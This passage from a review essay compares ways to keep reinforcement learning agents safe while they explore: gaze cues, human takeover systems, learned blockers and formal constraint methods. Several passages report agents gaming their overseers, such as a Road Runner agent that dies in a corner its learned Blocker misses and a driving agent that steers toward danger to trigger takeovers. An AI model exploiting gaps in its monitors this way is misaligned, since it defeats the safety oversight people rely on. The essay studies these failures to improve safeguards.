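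Suppose a kitchen robot values lowering its hand onto the stove ring at −50 in the original image and −10 in the blurred one, and values stepping forward at 5 in both. The penalty is the average difference, (40 + 0)/2 = 20. The robot can reduce it only by making its estimates depend less on the blurred background. Sophie had to learn about the oven again whenever an ingredient was in a different place. With EXPAND, a single "bad" might apply to many arrangements of the kitchen, which could prevent repeated accidents.

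A "bad" label also lowers the action's Q-value until it is a set margin below the best alternative's, so it affects what the agent tries next. In the experiments, though, the agent began by choosing every action at random, and the teacher gave feedback only after every fourth episode.

EXPAND needed about 35% less experience to learn Pong and a simple taxi game when a program acted as the teacher. In Montezuma's Revenge, a treasure-hunting game, it did no better than labels alone. In a car-racing game with human teachers, some gave 2,026 labels with boxes in the time others gave 2,405 plain labels, so drawing the boxes took little extra time. EXPAND clearly beat labels alone there too, but the score measured cars overtaken, not crashes.

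Guan and colleagues also tested a penalty that trains the agent's attention to match the boxes, similar to the gaze penalties in imitation learning. The agent did not learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks. They suspect that matching human attention conflicted with seeking reward, and that reinforcement learning is too unstable to handle such a conflict. An adaptation of AGIL's mask helped only in Pong. So a gaze method's success in imitation learning is weak evidence that it will work for an agent that explores.

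#### Learning to drive by trial and error

*AEGIS* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had more success by guiding a reinforcement learning agent's attention in CARLA. Twenty people wearing virtual reality headsets drove through six kinds of scenario, including a left turn across traffic and pedestrians hidden behind obstacles. A network learned from 600 minutes of eye tracking to predict where drivers look, and its predictions guided the layer of the agent that weighs different parts of the image. The agent controlled only the throttle and brake, while a conventional controller steered.

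Zhuang and colleagues report faster learning, more robust driving in unfamiliar towns and better collision avoidance in the left turn. They see it as an advantage that their method doesn't need a person available during training, unlike methods that replace the agent's bad actions. But this also means nobody can brake for the agent while it is still learning.

Newer work on driving has moved further from exploration. *FocusDrive* (2026) adds driver gaze to a planner built on a vision-language model and tests it on recorded scenes, where the other cars can't react to the planner's actions.

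The measures in these studies explain why it is so hard to tell whether gaze makes learning safer:

| Study | How the agent learns | What the researchers measured | Harm during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIL, Zhang and colleagues | Imitation | Game score, match with human actions | None possible, as the agent doesn't act |
| Coverage penalty, Saran and Short | Imitation, with some trial and error in two versions | Game score | Not reported |
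| GABRIL, Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Imitation | Game score, driving score that includes collisions | None possible |
| GRAIL, Prabhakar and colleagues | Imitation | Game score | None possible |
| ViSaRL, Liang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, imitation on the real robot | Task success, reward | Not reported |
| EXPAND, Guan and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Game score, experience needed | Not reported |
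| AEGIS, Zhuang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Learning speed, driving performance, collision avoidance | Not among the main findings |

A driving simulator can record every crash, so with little extra work researchers could report total crashes and crashes per action for agents with and without gaze.

### Reward design changes attention too

An agent's reward also affects what its network attends to, even without gaze data. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three simulated driving agents with the same kind of network and training data. The first received only penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The second was also rewarded for progress along its route. The third's reward also included terms for comfort, speeding and near-collisions, with a penalty that grew as the time to a predicted collision fell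 below 1.5 seconds.

The network spreads a fixed total of attention over its inputs, which describe the road, the planned route, the traffic lights, the car itself and nearby road users. The shares differed considerably:

| Reward | Planned route | Road layout | Other road users | Drives that ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic penalties | 7.1% | 63.2% | Not given | 2 of 3 |
| With route progress | 33.5% | 42.7% | 4.2% | 0 of 50 |
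| With comfort, speeding and near-collisions | 16.4% | 52.1% | 5.6% | 8 of 50 |

The third agent's attention to other road users tended to rise with collision risk. Benabdelouahad and colleagues also describe a lasting "vigilance" in calm traffic, where this agent gave other road users 151% more attention than the second agent. That figure is an average over only the 16 scenarios in which the difference was positive. The difference was absent or reversed in ten others, so the typical effect must be smaller.

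The third agent paid more attention to other road users than the second, but it hit something or left the road in eight of 50 scenarios, while the second never did in this sample. If the two were equally likely to fail, the same agent would account for all eight failures less than 1% of the time. Across the full validation set, however, the third agent was slightly more accurate, at 97.4% against 97.3%, so it is probably not the worse driver in general.

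The study compared attention using one trained agent for each reward, so repeating the training might give somewhat different shares of attention. The third reward added three terms at once, so the extra attention may not come from the near-collision penalty alone. The study measured only agents that had finished training and has no count of crashes during training.

These results suggest one way a gaze penalty could fail. If the reward makes the route more useful to the network while the penalty pushes the network's attention towards pedestrians, the route and the pedestrians compete for the same total attention. This may be the kind of conflict Guan and colleagues suspected.

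### Does attention show what drives a decision?

A network can give an object a lot of attention without using it to decide. Suppose a car brakes when a score exceeds 0.5, and the score is the sum of each object's attention times the signal the network extracts from it. The traffic light has 90% of the attention, but its signal is 0 whether it is red or green. The dashboard lamp has 10%, and its signal is 10 when lit and 0 when off. The score is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 with the lamp on and 0 with it off, so the car brakes only when the lamp is on, even though the attention map suggests that the network relies on the traffic light.

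A gaze penalty would be small for this car. If the driver looked only at the traffic light, a penalty computed from these attention shares would be ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Benabdelouahad and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace, who found in 2019 that attention weights often don't match other measures of an input's importance. They also cite a reply from the same year by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who argued that the weights can be informative if researchers validate them properly. Benabdelouahad and colleagues therefore claim only that reward changes attention, not that attention explains what their agents do.

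A better test is to change part of the image and see whether the decision changes. Saran and Short blurred one spot at a time and measured the effect on the network's output. In Breakout, a network trained with the gaze penalty relied on the ball, while one trained without the penalty did not. In Ms. Pac-Man, even with the penalty, the network did not rely on both of the places the player was attending to. For the car, the equivalent test is to switch off the dashboard lamp in an image of a red light and check whether the network still brakes.

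## How do attention cues compare with human intervention and formal safety limits?

In a direct comparison in Sophie's Kitchen, people prevented more failures when they could see a robot's next action and replace it than when they could only mark objects and give rewards. But someone has to check every action, and several later methods use a trained program for part of that work. Formal methods don't require anyone to be present during training, but a designer has to specify in advance what a person watching would have noticed.

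### Marking an object or replacing an action

Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 40 people to use two systems to teach Sophie to bake the cake. One combined all of Thomaz and Breazeal's tools: rewards, guidance marks, Sophie's gaze and undo. The other was SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies). With SPARC, Sophie looks at the object or place involved in her next action, waits two seconds, and then acts. If the person clicks on a different object or place during the wait, Sophie does what the click indicates instead.

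In SPARC, players can also click on places, so a player who sees Sophie holding the eggs and looking towards the oven can send her to the table. Guidance marks could not do this.

In SPARC, which has no reward button, an action receives a reward of 0.25 if the person lets it pass, 0.5 if the person chooses it, and nothing if the person rejects it.

Each participant taught three sessions with one system and then three with the other, starting afresh each time, and half the participants began with each system. A session allowed up to 25 minutes of training, followed by one run in which Sophie worked alone.

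| | Guidance and rewards | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Median teaching time in three sessions, system used first | 16.3, 7.4 and 6.2 min | 9.0, 3.6 and 2.5 min |
| Median teaching time in three sessions, system used second | 9.4, 5.2 and 3.0 min | 4.0, 2.5 and 1.5 min |
| Average workload rating, system used first | 12.9 | 8.95 |
| Average workload rating, system used second | 13.9 | 7.44 |
| Average failures, expert teacher | 3.2 | 0 |
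| Average teaching time, expert teacher | 4.5 min | 0.6 min |

Participants had fewer failures with SPARC in every session (p < .002 for each comparison). In the last SPARC session, the median was zero failures in both groups. Sophie also completed more of the recipe's six steps alone after being taught with SPARC. With guidance and rewards, 12.5% of participants taught Sophie the whole task at least once, while SPARC led to 79 successes, presumably out of 120 sessions. Thirty-eight people preferred SPARC, although ten found the other system more natural.

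#### A changed learning rule

Part of this gap comes from the way Senft and colleagues rebuilt the game. They didn't have the original code, so they made Sophie always take the action with the highest value, and they changed the update rule for both systems to

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Standard Q-learning has the next state $s'$ inside the "max". Without it, the value of the finished cake can't spread back to earlier steps, so Sophie learns each step only from its own reward. The researchers wanted to be sure that anything she learned came from the teacher, and they acknowledge that standard Q-learning would have done better.

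The change hurts guidance and rewards much more than SPARC, because the two systems respond differently when the player gives no feedback. Suppose all values start at 0, Sophie correctly puts the bowl on the table, and the player doesn't react. With guidance and rewards, she receives only the step penalty of −0.04. The value of the correct action falls below that of every untried one, so next time she does something else. With SPARC, she receives 0.25 and repeats the action. Under the original rule, the reward for finishing the cake would eventually have raised the value of placing the bowl. In Thomaz and Breazeal's own study, only one player in 13 failed to teach the task, although those players also knew more about machine learning.

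The difference in failures is better supported than the difference in learning. The expert, one of the researchers, followed the best possible strategy with both systems but still couldn't prevent about three disasters per session with guidance and rewards, because they gave the expert no way to stop the next action.

SPARC's protection depends on the teacher reacting within two seconds. If the teacher looks away while Sophie prepares to put the eggs in the oven, she puts them in and, under the published algorithm, receives a reward of 0.25 for the disaster.

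### Training a program to block

Saunders and colleagues tried to keep the protection of human oversight without needing a person throughout training. In their experiments with three Atari games, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours and blocked each catastrophic action. They then trained a neural network, called the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. It replaced the researcher for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed. Because missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a harmless action, they set the Blocker to intervene even when it had fairly low confidence that an action was catastrophic.

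| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by agents it had not been trained on, including an agent the researchers had previously rewarded for going there.

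Road Runner was harder because an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, a coyote, to kill it. The Blocker did not recognise this unusual position as dangerous, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight.

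The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Even at the lower rate, 16 million frames would include about 1,600 deaths.

All three catastrophes were also easy to prevent at the last moment. A person can move a paddle away from the forbidden zone without being good at Pong. Losing a point is harder to prevent this way, because the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier.

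#### The cost of teaching the Blocker

The Blocker needs to see enough attempted catastrophes, and a person has to watch until they happen. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one frame, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes needed to train the Blocker, and ρ is the number of frames per attempt. In Pong, this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. At that rate, the same training set would take 110 days.

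A person must therefore watch a more careful agent for longer to train its Blocker. Attention cues could have the same effect, since steering the agent away from danger leaves the Blocker fewer catastrophes to learn from. For Montezuma's Revenge, with falls from ledges as the catastrophe, Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

### Taking over in driving

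When a car is heading for a barrier, someone has to steer it away, so cancelling an action is not enough. Takeover methods let a guardian drive for a few moments, and the agent learns from what the guardian does.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced EGPO for the driving simulator MetaDrive in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*. In their main experiments, the guardian is a program that already drives well. At each step, it calculates the probability that it would choose the agent's action, and takes over driving if that probability is below a threshold η.

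This check is strongest when there are few possible actions. Suppose the guardian chooses an unsafe action with a probability of at most 0.001 in any state, and accepts only actions it would choose with a probability of at least 0.05. No unsafe action can pass, because the guardian would have to choose it at least 5% of the time.

Steering and braking are continuous, and for them Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result. If ε is the guardian's highest probability of an unsafe action, the expected discounted number of failures in training is at most

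$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K\right)$$

where K measures how wide a range of actions the guardian accepts. With γ = 0.99 and the numbers above, the guardian driving alone would have a bound of 0.1, while the bound with the agent is at least 2.1. The proof also relies on the agent's probability density never exceeding 1, which Peng and colleagues don't list as an assumption. A policy that keeps its steering within a narrow band can break this condition.

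A guardian also gives the agent an incentive to drive dangerously, because doing so makes the guardian, a better driver, take over. When Peng and colleagues removed the penalty for takeovers, the agent learned to steer toward the edge of the road and completed no drives when tested without the guardian.

They also ran a small trial with a human guardian on a single map. The car crashed 6.14 times in 15,000 steps, compared with 452.5 times in 185,000 steps for a standard safe learning method. That is about 0.4 crashes per 1,000 steps, compared with 2.4.

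#### HACO and the human driver

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, made the human guardian the main case. In their method, HACO, a person sits at a steering wheel and takes over when the simulated car gets into trouble. The agent receives no reward from the simulator. Whenever the person takes over, the algorithm raises the estimated value of the person's action and lowers that of the agent's. It also charges the agent at the first step of each takeover:

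$$C = 1 - \cos(a_{\text{agent}}, a_{\text{human}})$$

The cosine compares the directions of the two actions, each written as a pair of numbers for steering and speed. If the agent accelerates straight ahead while the person brakes, C is 2. If both brake, C is 0, even if the agent brakes much too gently. In that case, the agent can learn that its action was wrong only from the change in estimated values.

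Li and colleagues chose this mild penalty because people react late. With a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover, the agent could be punished for an action that was already correcting the mistake, and it learned to stay parked at the starting point.

They compared HACO with methods that use SAC and PPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Each crash counts as one violation:

| Method | Steps in training | Violations in training | Per 1,000 steps (calculated) | Violations per test drive | Test drives completed |
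|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SAC with a cost limit | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 73% |
| SAC with a crash penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 82% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 1,000,000 | 4,360 | 4.4 | 1.71 | 21% |
| PPO with a cost limit | 1,000,000 | 11,640 | 11.6 | 1.18 | 51% |

SAC with a cost limit had about 61 times as many violations as HACO, but only 1.8 times as many per step. As with guidance in Sophie's Kitchen, most of the difference comes from shorter training, since SAC trained for 33 times as many steps. These calculated rates probably understate HACO's protection, though, because its 30,000 steps all come at the start of training, when an agent drives worst, while the other methods' averages include hundreds of thousands of later steps.

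In a session of about 50 minutes, the person drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps and had to watch the rest. Once the car drove alone, it crashed about as often per drive as the cars trained without a person.

#### Asking for help instead of waiting for it

HACO assumes that the person notices danger in time. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan tested less reliable people. Their participants were students with little or no MetaDrive experience, and the researchers added random delays and changes of speed.

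In the AGSA method, a second program decides when to call the person. The person drives for a short stretch, then reports whether the call was justified and whether this stretch went better than the previous one. The driving agent learns from a reward of −1 for the action just before each call and 0 otherwise, not by copying the person.

Proxy value propagation (PVP), one of the methods compared with AGSA, is a 2023 successor to HACO that gives high values to human actions and low values to the agent actions a person has overridden. In 20,000 steps, PVP had a safety cost of 64 and needed a person's attention throughout, while AGSA had a safety cost of 51 and needed a person for 7,900 steps. Participants also rated AGSA as far less demanding and less stressful.

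AGSA's car completed 40% of its test drives, against 17% for PVP. But it had 5.8 violations per drive, compared with 3.9 for RLIF, which penalises the agent whenever a person steps in. Nobody watches an AGSA car between calls, so nobody catches a danger that the calling program fails to detect.

More recent work continues to shift effort away from the person. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) builds on PVP and measures human effort as the share of training data that comes from the person, which leaves out the time spent watching. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) trained a real vehicle. Human takeovers were frequent in the first 10,000 steps, then fell, but rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete its route without help.

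*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports better safety and less work for the operator than earlier takeover methods in both MetaDrive and CARLA. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned program chooses when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, but a person must still be ready to take over if the program fails.

### Putting a price on harm

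Formal methods start from the constrained Markov decision process and its cost limit d. The most common approach turns the limit into a price λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] - d\Big)$$

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty weight and adjusting that weight. It raises the weight if the cost was above the limit d and lowers it if the cost was below d.

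Suppose the kitchen robot can take a short route past the stove, worth 10 points with an average of 0.3 burns per trip, or a detour worth 8 points with no burns. The limit is an average of 0.1 burns per trip. The penalty per burn, λ, starts at 0 and changes after every ten trips by the burn rate minus the limit. The robot prefers the short route until 10 − 0.3λ falls below 8, which happens when λ exceeds 6.67. Since λ rises by 0.2 per update while the robot takes the short route, the switch takes 34 updates. By then the robot has made 340 trips and burned its hand about 100 times.

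While the robot takes the detour, the penalty per burn falls by 0.1 per update. After two updates it drops below 6.67, and the robot goes back to the stove. It then alternates, with ten trips past the stove for every twenty on the detour. The robot exceeds its limit one third of the time but still meets it on average, with exactly 0.1 burns per trip.

Peng and colleagues use the same method to limit takeovers, with d set to 20 per episode. To reduce the swings, they also adjust the penalty weight according to the current excess and its rate of change. Without this correction, EGPO's success rate fell from 85% to 67%.

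The designer needs only a cost function and a limit, but the penalty cannot rise until the agent has caused harm. Under idealised conditions, the method ends with an average cost within the limit, but the policies it produces during training may exceed that limit.

#### Limiting each update

Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) in 2017 to bring every update within the limit. Each update has three steps:

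1. From recent experience, the algorithm estimates how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost.
2. It considers only policies whose action probabilities stay close to the current ones, with an average difference of at most δ.
3. Among these, it picks the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is at most d. If there is none, it simply reduces the cost.

The predictions come from the old policy's experience, so they can be wrong for the new one. Achiam and colleagues prove that the discounted cost can exceed the limit by at most

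$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in expected cost that the new choice of action causes in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and $\epsilon_C$ = 0.1, the bound is 140. If the robot can burn its hand at most once per step, its discounted cost can never exceed 100, so here the guarantee rules out nothing.

In Li and colleagues' driving test, CPO had fewer than half as many violations as PPO with a cost limit. But cars trained with CPO completed only 21% of their drives, compared with 51% for PPO, so CPO may have had fewer violations partly because its cars made little progress.

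### Ruling out actions and keeping a safe fallback

A *shield* removes dangerous actions before the agent can choose them. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described the approach for reinforcement learning in 2018. The designer writes a safety rule and a model of how actions can lead to breaking it. A program then works backwards:

1. It marks every state that breaks the rule.
2. It marks any state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more.
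3. During training, it removes each action that could lead to a marked state.

In Sophie's Kitchen, when Sophie stands at the empty oven with the eggs, the shield would remove "put down" and leave her the two turns. It could prevent every disaster from the first action, without any information about how to bake a cake. The second step matters more for a car, which may already have no safe action left if it is moving fast towards a nearby wall.

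The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If the designer forgets that a spoon in the oven also causes a disaster, the shield won't stop the robot from putting one there. A shield that allows no risk would rightly forbid every move along the edge of the windy clifftop, but in a kitchen where any movement has a tiny chance of breaking something, it would stop the robot from moving at all.

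#### Recovery policies and a safe guide

A *recovery policy* replaces the exact model with a learned estimate of risk. In Recovery RL, which Brijen Thananjeyan and colleagues published in 2021, the agent first learns from recorded examples, including failures, how likely each action is to end in harm. It then uses one policy for the task and another to return to safety. If the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The method requires examples of failure, and it doesn't protect the agent when the risk estimate is wrong.

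SaGui (Qisong Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains a safe guide before anyone knows the task. The guide learns to explore within a safety limit in a laboratory or simulator where accidents are acceptable. A second agent, the student, then learns the real task, and the guide can act in its place where the student might be unsafe. Training also pulls the student's choices towards the guide's, and this pull gradually weakens as the student improves.

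SaGui's guide learns about the dangers but not the task, so it could complement guidance from a person who knows the task, such as a player marking Sophie's next ingredient. SaGui's protection depends on the real setting having the same dangers as the one where the guide learned.

#### Exploring from a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues also begin with a cautious policy, which could come from a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act only as long as the cautious one could still finish the episode within the cost limit. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come:

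$$\text{cost so far} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

Here $Q_c$ estimates the cost of taking the new action and then following the cautious policy. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the agent's model of the world is uncertain.

Suppose the limit is 1, the robot has already used 0.4, and discounting is negligible. A shortcut followed by cautious driving would add at most 0.5, for a total of 0.9, so the robot takes the shortcut. The shortcut adds 0.2, bringing the total to 0.6. The next shortcut, followed by cautious driving, could add 0.45. That would bring the total to 1.05, which is over the limit, so the cautious policy takes over for that step.

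The agent practises new behaviour in its own model of the world, where a simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to step in. The agent then receives the reward it could expect from the cautious policy, so it gains by finding safe behaviour that earns more. A bonus for uncertain situations encourages it to collect data there. As the model improves, the estimate of future cost becomes less pessimistic and the agent can try more.

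SOOPER's guarantee holds for every training episode with high probability. It assumes a safe starting policy, a world that changes smoothly, and accurate estimates of the model's uncertainty. The practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, which may not be accurate.

In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the cautious policy under slightly wrong physics and then let SOOPER learn under the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in all five. They also trained a small remote-controlled race car to drive around tyres to a goal. Over five runs, it earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and again stayed within the limit.

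### Which numbers can be compared

The figures in the last column of the table below can be compared fairly only within one study, such as between Senft and colleagues' two systems or among Li and colleagues' driving methods. A failure in Sophie's Kitchen is a ruined cake, while a violation in MetaDrive is a collision. Xue and colleagues also count leaving the road, and their drivers were beginners working with artificial delays, so AGSA's 51 violations don't show that it is less safe than HACO with 30. Road Runner's figure is a rate per frame, and Wendl and colleagues report whether the cost stayed within a limit that may itself allow some harm.

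| Method | What the person or designer must know | When it acts | What is guaranteed | Violations reported in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention cues, Thomaz | Which object to use next | Before the action | Nothing | 11.8 per player, 18.9 without cues |
| SPARC, Senft and colleagues | Which actions are right | Before the action, within two seconds | Nothing if the teacher is late | 0 with an expert, 3.2 with guidance and rewards |
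| Learned blocker, Saunders and colleagues | What a catastrophe looks like and which action averts it | Before the action | Nothing once the network takes over | 0 in two games, 0.0001 per frame in the third |
| EGPO with a person, Peng and colleagues | How to drive and when to step in | At the action | A loose bound, proved for a guardian that follows the probability rule | 6.14 in 15,000 steps |
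| HACO, Li and colleagues | How to drive and when to step in | At the action | A bound that depends on the guardian | 30 in 30,000 steps |
| AGSA, Xue and colleagues | How to drive briefly and judge the result | When the program calls | A bound that depends on how well it learns human preferences | 51 in 20,000 steps, including leaving the road |
| Lagrange multiplier | A cost function and a limit | After harm has occurred | Average cost within the limit at the end, under idealised conditions | 1,840 in 1,000,000 steps with SAC |
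| Constrained policy optimisation | A cost function and a limit | At each policy update | A limit on the excess cost, often too loose to help | 4,360 in 1,000,000 steps |
| Shield | A safety rule and a correct model of the dangers | Before the action | The rule holds if the model is right and a safe action exists | No comparable count |
| Recovery policy | Examples that include failures | Before the action | Nothing if the risk estimate is wrong | No comparable count |
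| SaGui | A safe place to train with the same dangers | Before the action and at policy updates | Nothing if the dangers differ | No comparable count |
| SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues | A cautious policy that is already safe, a cost function and a limit | Before the action | Expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability | Limit never exceeded in the reported tasks |

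## When does human guidance make exploration less safe?

Human guidance can make exploration less safe when the advice is wrong, when the person misses a danger, when the agent never learns about hazards the person steered it around, or when the agent learns to behave well only under supervision. Most of the evidence comes from small simulations, and much of it measures lost reward rather than accidents.

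### Wrong advice

How much incorrect advice an agent can tolerate depends on how it uses the advice. To test this in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) varied how often a simulated teacher gave advice and how often that advice was correct. In Cart-Pole, one of their tasks, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It earns one point per step, and an episode ends when the pole falls or after 200 steps, so a lower score generally means earlier falls.

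The teacher recommended a push, which the program turned into +10 for that push and −10 for the other. The agent used these numbers in one of four ways:

- *Action biasing* adds them to the Q-values only at the moment of choice.
- *Control sharing* makes the agent follow the teacher some of the time and its own policy otherwise.
- *Reward shaping* adds them to the reward.
- *Q augmentation* adds them to the Q-values themselves.

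When the teacher gave guidance on only 1% of steps but was right 80% of the time, all four methods learned faster than ordinary Q-learning. When it gave guidance at every step and was right half the time, all four did far worse than Q-learning, and control sharing never settled on a policy. At 51% accuracy, reward shaping slightly outperformed Q-learning.

With two actions, advice that is right half the time is no better than choosing at random. An agent using action biasing follows it anyway, unless its own Q-values favor the other action by more than 20. With reward shaping, the errors can cancel out. If the advice is right 51% of the time, the better push earns an average bonus of 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 10 = 0.2, and the worse push loses an average of 0.2. Over thousands of steps the agent can learn from this small difference, whereas an agent that simply follows the advice still makes the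 wrong push 49% of the time.

The accuracy at which advice stops helping can differ from 50%. In a small version of Pac-Man with four possible moves, a teacher who guessed would be right a quarter of the time. With a teacher who was right 55% of the time, reward shaping and Q augmentation did about as well as Q-learning without a teacher, and the other two methods did somewhat better.

Advice can also speed up learning and still cause accidents. When the kitchen robot explores alone, it touches the hot ring on one visit in fifty. Suppose a teacher chooses every action and is right 95% of the time, but every mistake sends the robot's hand to the ring because it is next to the cup. The robot then burns its hand on one visit in twenty.

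Yu and colleagues also had ten volunteers train the agents. In Pac-Man, action biasing was among the better single methods, but the researchers describe an "error curse", in which an occasional wrong instruction biases what the agent learns. To counter this, their algorithm tracks how much reward each of the four methods earns and switches between them. It did better than any single method, though the researchers did not isolate the effect of one error. They also reported reward, not deaths, although each death subtracted 500 points. In Cart-Pole, when they raised the teacher's rewards from 10 to 100, a few errors damaged reward shaping and Q augmentation, so keeping human rewards small is another safeguard.

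A mistaken warning can do lasting harm. According to *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, an agent may never find the best policy if bad advice keeps it from trying the right action. If someone wrongly tells the clifftop robot to stay off the inland row, it will keep walking along the edge. In the study's twenty-person trial, people who recommended actions gave more accurate advice than those who judged actions afterwards, so asking for recommendations instead of judgments can reduce errors.

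Another remedy is to learn from people's judgements instead of copying their actions. Xue and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot with artificial teachers who performed at about 20%, 50% and 100% of the best known level. A method that copied the teacher scored 12, 20 and 58, while AGSA, which learns from judgements, scored 114, 109 and 129. But the program derived the judgements from the true rewards or from value estimates, so even the teachers who acted badly judged well. A person who doesn't recognise a danger will probably act badly and also misjudge the robot's actions.

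### Missed dangers

Even a person who knows what is dangerous needs time to react. The frame-by-frame Atari recordings were based on a reaction time of a quarter of a second, during which a robot that decides every 33 milliseconds makes seven more decisions. Researchers who assign feedback to earlier actions have assumed delays of up to about a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. Yu and colleagues let their volunteers slow the game down by pressing a key, which works well in a simulator but not on a road.

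Attention also tends to decline during long periods of watching, especially if little happens. This problem gets worse as the agent improves and makes fewer mistakes. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid its forbidden zone, for example, a person would have had to watch for about 22 hours to see it try to enter once.

An agent that learns to attempt fewer dangerous actions can still have more accidents if its supervisor becomes less attentive. Suppose an untrained agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions and an alert supervisor stops 99% of them, so ten get through. Later the agent attempts only 100, but the supervisor is now bored and stops 80%, so twenty get through.

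Experiments with learning agents give little evidence of how fast this decline sets in. Xue and colleagues limited sessions to thirty minutes, followed by at least three hours of rest. Participants still rated the concentration required at 4.5 and 4.7 out of 5 for two methods that needed constant watching, compared with 1.6 for AGSA. A system that asks for help too often can also wear out the attention it depends on. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* cites work by Cakmak and Thomaz in which a stream of questions from the learner made some people "turn their brain off".

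To reduce their volunteers' work, Yu and colleagues had the program repeat a person's last feedback until the person gave new feedback. This works while the pole keeps falling to the right. Near a real hazard, the program could keep sending "go on" after the situation has changed.

The usual remedy is to let a program decide when to call the person. It doesn't always work, as the driving results of Xue and colleagues show. Each car drove 20,000 steps in training, and the safety cost counts collisions and leaving the road:

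| Method | When the person acts | Steps that needed the person | Safety cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | When the person sees a need | 20,000 | 64 |
| RLIF | When the person sees a need | 20,000 | 63 |
| EnsembleDAgger | When the agent is uncertain | 17,300 | 55 |
| Failure detection | When people intervened in similar situations | 9,400 | 66 |
| BCVA | When the predicted chance of success is low | 12,900 | 74 |
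| AGSA | When a program trained on people's judgements of its calls expects a benefit | 7,900 | 51 |

Two of the four methods that call a person for help had a higher cost than having the person watch constantly. In one drive shown by Xue and colleagues, the uncertainty method was unlikely to call for help when the car was pointing in a dangerous direction. They explain that a dangerous place stops looking uncertain after a few visits. In the same drive, failure detection called for help at a safe moment, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards.

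Recording where people look does not solve the problem either, because people can look straight at something without noticing it, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. Suppose a driver's eyes pass over a pedestrian without registering them, and the driver keeps going. The gaze map marks the pedestrian as important, but the recorded action is to drive on. A network trained on both could learn to attend to pedestrians but keep driving.

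Even when people notice an object, their gaze doesn't show what they think of it. Looking at a cup they want leaves the same bright spot on the map as looking at a hot ring they want to avoid. The system needs a separate signal for danger, such as a "bad" label on the action.

### Hazards the agent never met

A person who always steers the kitchen robot away from the stove prevents burns, but the Q-value for touching the ring stays at 0, so when the person leaves, the robot has learned nothing about the ring.

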